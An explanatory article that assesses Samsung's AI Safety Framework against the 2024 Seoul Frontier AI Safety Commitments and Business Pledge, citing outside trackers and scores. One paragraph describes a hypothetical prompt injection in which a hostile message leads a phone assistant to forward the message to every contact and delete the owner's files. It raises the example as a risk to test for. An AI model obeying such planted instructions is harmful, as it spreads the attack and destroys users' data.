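Samsung's ethics principles deal mainly with everyday harms such as bias and poor disclosure. In May 2024, at an international meeting on AI safety called the AI Seoul Summit, the company also made promises about severe risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. It signed two documents there in two days. Samsung may have confused the two documents, which are easy to mix up.

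### Two documents in two days

On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government listed 16 companies that had agreed to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed up in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

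The original signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and the text includes no penalty for breaking them.

The Seoul AI Business Pledge followed on 22 May. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) lists 14 original signatories, including Samsung, plus Cisco, which joined that August. The signatories promised to have internal policies for finding risks, using test results and responding to safety incidents. They also promised to work on ways of marking AI-generated content, cooperate with start-ups and launch services for socially vulnerable people. The pledge has no deadline and doesn't require signatories to publish a framework or set thresholds.

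Eight companies, including Samsung, signed both documents. Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed only the pledge, which included no promise to set thresholds. Samsung therefore committed to more than most of its Korean peers.

### Eight commitments and five pages

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, has eight numbered commitments. The first four depend on one another. A company assesses a model's risks throughout its life, including before release. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it will keep risks below them. It also decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or releasing the model.

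METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, quotes a good example of a threshold from Anthropic's policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. People can disagree about where Anthropic set the threshold, but a model can clearly fail the test.

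Under the other four commitments, a company keeps investing in these abilities, assigns responsibility internally, tells the public how it is carrying out its commitments, and explains what part outsiders play. The table pairs each commitment with the closest passage in Samsung's AI Safety Framework, published in February 2025.

| Commitment | Closest passage in Samsung's framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
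| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Model & System: "periodical model evaluation" during development and afterwards, but no mention of severe risks | Partly met |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None; under Evaluation & Testing, evaluators only compare the model with "reference models" | Absent |
| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risks below the thresholds | Operation & Maintenance: "retraining models or selecting a more safe model to deploy" | Partly met |
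| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold, including when to stop | None; under Operation & Maintenance, evaluators only plan a re-assessment | Absent |
| V. Keep investing in these abilities | Governance Operation: the AI Strategy Team "updates processes" as laws change | Partly met |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | Governance Operation: "an operational team to monitor and manage" the framework | Partly met |
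| VII. Tell the public how the company carries this out | The document as a whole, which has no test results | Partly met |
| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks | None | Absent |

The three gaps matter more than the five partial matches because the other commitments depend on the thresholds. Even "partly met" is generous for the third commitment, since Samsung explains how it reduces risks but sets no level to keep them below. Choosing a safer model would in effect shelve the riskier one. This is the closest Samsung comes to a condition for halting deployment, but developers don't have to choose the safer model.

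The framework also covers different risks from those the signatories had in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that most frontier frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously, and that only a minority deal with subjects such as unlawful discrimination at scale. Samsung tests for bias and toxicity, and it discusses attacks on its models but not attacks that its models could help someone carry out. Its website lists "dangerous information" as a risk, which might include instructions for making weapons, but Samsung doesn't explain the term.

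In its latest summary of the framework, Samsung (2026) adds tools for "fundamental rights impact assessments", which examine how a system could affect rights such as privacy and equal treatment. The addition is useful, but it relates more to the ethics principles than to severe risks.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Under the eighth commitment, a company has to explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so Samsung could satisfy it with one sentence stating that nobody outside the company reviews its models. Setting thresholds would take more work, but a company can base them on where and how people use a model as well as on what the model can do, as long as someone can check whether the model has crossed them.

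That flexibility would suit Samsung, whose most serious risk may come from the number of its devices. For example, a hostile message might be able to make a phone's assistant forward it to every contact and then delete the owner's files. An attack that would be a nuisance on one phone could be a disaster on 100 million. Samsung could set a limit on how often such an attack may succeed in testing, and hold back the assistant if the limit is exceeded.

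Signatories affirmed a list of good practices alongside the eight commitments. Samsung does fairly well on helping people recognise AI-generated images, through the labels and Content Credentials on Galaxy phones. It does badly on publicly reporting what its models can and cannot do, since it appears to have published no model card for Gauss. The list also includes red teaming by both company staff and outsiders, but Samsung's framework has no role for outside testers.

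### The pledge that Samsung says it fulfilled

Samsung's AI ethics page of June 2026 states that the company fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge in February 2025, when it took part in the Paris summit and announced its AI Safety Framework. The AI ethics chapter of its 2026 annual report makes the same claim. Neither mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

This is odd, because the Business Pledge didn't require a published framework or set a deadline. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments required one by the Paris summit. Samsung was therefore almost certainly responding to those commitments when it published its framework, and METR described the framework as a response to them a month later.

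Samsung's staff may have confused the two Seoul documents, an easy mistake in a short summary written a year later. The company may also prefer to measure itself against the less demanding one. Its publications don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a reader who relied on them would not learn that Samsung had promised to set thresholds.

Samsung's claim is reasonable for testing, because its framework has procedures for evaluating models and passing the results to developers, as the pledge requires. But the framework has no procedure for responding to a safety incident, which is also part of the pledge. The signatories also agreed to work towards developing AI in line with several other initiatives, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The thresholds are therefore still relevant even on Samsung's own account, though the pledge's wording on this point is much looser.

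Samsung's page covers the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. As of 26 June 2026, the page had no commitment from the India summit planned for February 2026 and no framework newer than the 2025 one. Several other developers revised their frameworks during 2025, adding sections on harmful manipulation and on AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### How outsiders count Samsung

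Most of the groups that track the Seoul commitments have not scored Samsung's framework. In March 2025, METR compared the policies of 12 companies by checking which of nine common elements each contained, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. It mentioned Samsung and IBM only in a footnote, as companies that had published "similar documents". METR still counted 12 policies in its December 2025 update.

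METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, puts Samsung in its own category. According to the list, six signatories have published no framework, and IBM has summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. Samsung has published an "on-device AI Safety Framework", but METR does not say whether this meets its Seoul commitment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment. A team from the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the texts and two more checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The team chose the companies that had kept their promise to publish a framework and listed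 the same six as METR for breaking it, but Samsung is in neither group.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, counting eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to publish a framework. Eight signatories are missing from METR's 12, including Samsung. If the two teams counted the same 12 policies, Zhang and colleagues must have decided that Samsung's framework did not qualify.

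The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which it announced nine days after the deadline. Ten of the companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Samsung was one of the 16, but the announcement does not give its grade. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' technology agency, later summarised the tracker's results as six companies that met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short, also without giving Samsung's result.

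The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risks, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices. Its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covers eight companies and leaves out Samsung. By July 2026, the institute was grading nine companies on 37 indicators, with seven outside reviewers, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The ninth was probably Mistral, which Axios names but which is not on the earlier list.

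All of these assessments rely heavily on what companies publish. Samsung might have thresholds in an internal document that assessors have no way of knowing about. But publication was part of the promise, so unpublished thresholds would only partly fulfil it.

METR's list includes Naver, the Korean internet company, even though Naver's framework has no capability thresholds of the kind METR looks for. The framework covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons, and it has conditions for halting a model's release, but Stelling and colleagues gave it only 10%, the second-lowest score. So Samsung could probably join the list by adding a page on severe risks and a rule for when it would hold a model back.

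### Whether Samsung is a frontier developer

Samsung has a plausible defence that does not appear in the framework or on its AI ethics page. AGORA's copy of the commitments defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It also limits every reference to a model or system to frontier ones. If Samsung makes only small models for phones and appliances, the thresholds would not apply to any of them.

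The evidence mostly supports this for Samsung's own models. At least two of the Gauss versions in the test code for its phone software appear small enough to run on a phone. In June 2026 the device division gave its staff ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which it would have had less reason to do if Gauss were as good. Samsung signed the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute does not grade it, though it does grade two companies that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The institute presumably looks for leading developers and does not see Samsung as one. Without benchmark scores for Gauss, outsiders cannot check how far behind the larger versions are.

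Samsung nevertheless signed the Seoul commitments. The governments announced it as a signatory alongside OpenAI and Google, and ITU later described the signatories, naming Samsung, as "frontier-model developers". The Business Pledge was available if Samsung wanted to promise responsible AI in general terms. If Samsung later decided that thresholds were unnecessary, it could explain why in a public update, as signatories had agreed to do when they changed their approach.

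A threshold is most useful when a company sets it before it has a model that could cross it. Signatories agreed to monitor how close their models were to the thresholds, which only makes sense if they set the thresholds early. METR has drafted an example framework for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, as an illustration and not a recommendation. Samsung could write that it has no frontier model today, describe the test results that would change that assessment, and commit to setting thresholds before releasing a frontier model.

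The defence is weaker for AI that Samsung gets from other companies. The commitments cover frontier systems as well as models, and deployment as well as development, so a Galaxy AI feature built on one of Google's best models could count as a frontier system that Samsung deploys. Samsung's framework concentrates on on-device AI and does not explain who assesses severe risks in features that run on Google's servers. Samsung might answer that the commitments apply to companies' own systems and that Google already has a framework for its models. That division of labour would be fair if Samsung's framework described it.

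Even a small model could become dangerous without ever counting as frontier AI, because the definition compares it with the best current models. METR notes that OpenAI rated its o1-preview model a medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. If a phone model caught up with o1-preview, it could give the same help while remaining far behind the newest models. Samsung also could not monitor its use on people's phones or take back copies they had extracted. Samsung would therefore have good reason to set a threshold for such a model, even though the commitments would not require one.

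According to Stelling and colleagues, EU rules and a Californian law now call for safety frameworks from developers of the most powerful models, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. If Samsung's models are as modest as the defence assumes, these requirements are unlikely to apply to it. The Seoul commitments would then be its only promise to set thresholds.

Samsung can reasonably argue that the commitments' definition of frontier AI excludes the small Gauss models on its phones, so it doesn't have to set thresholds for them. It has a much weaker case for not explaining why it signed, which of its products it considers frontier AI, or what would make it stop a release.
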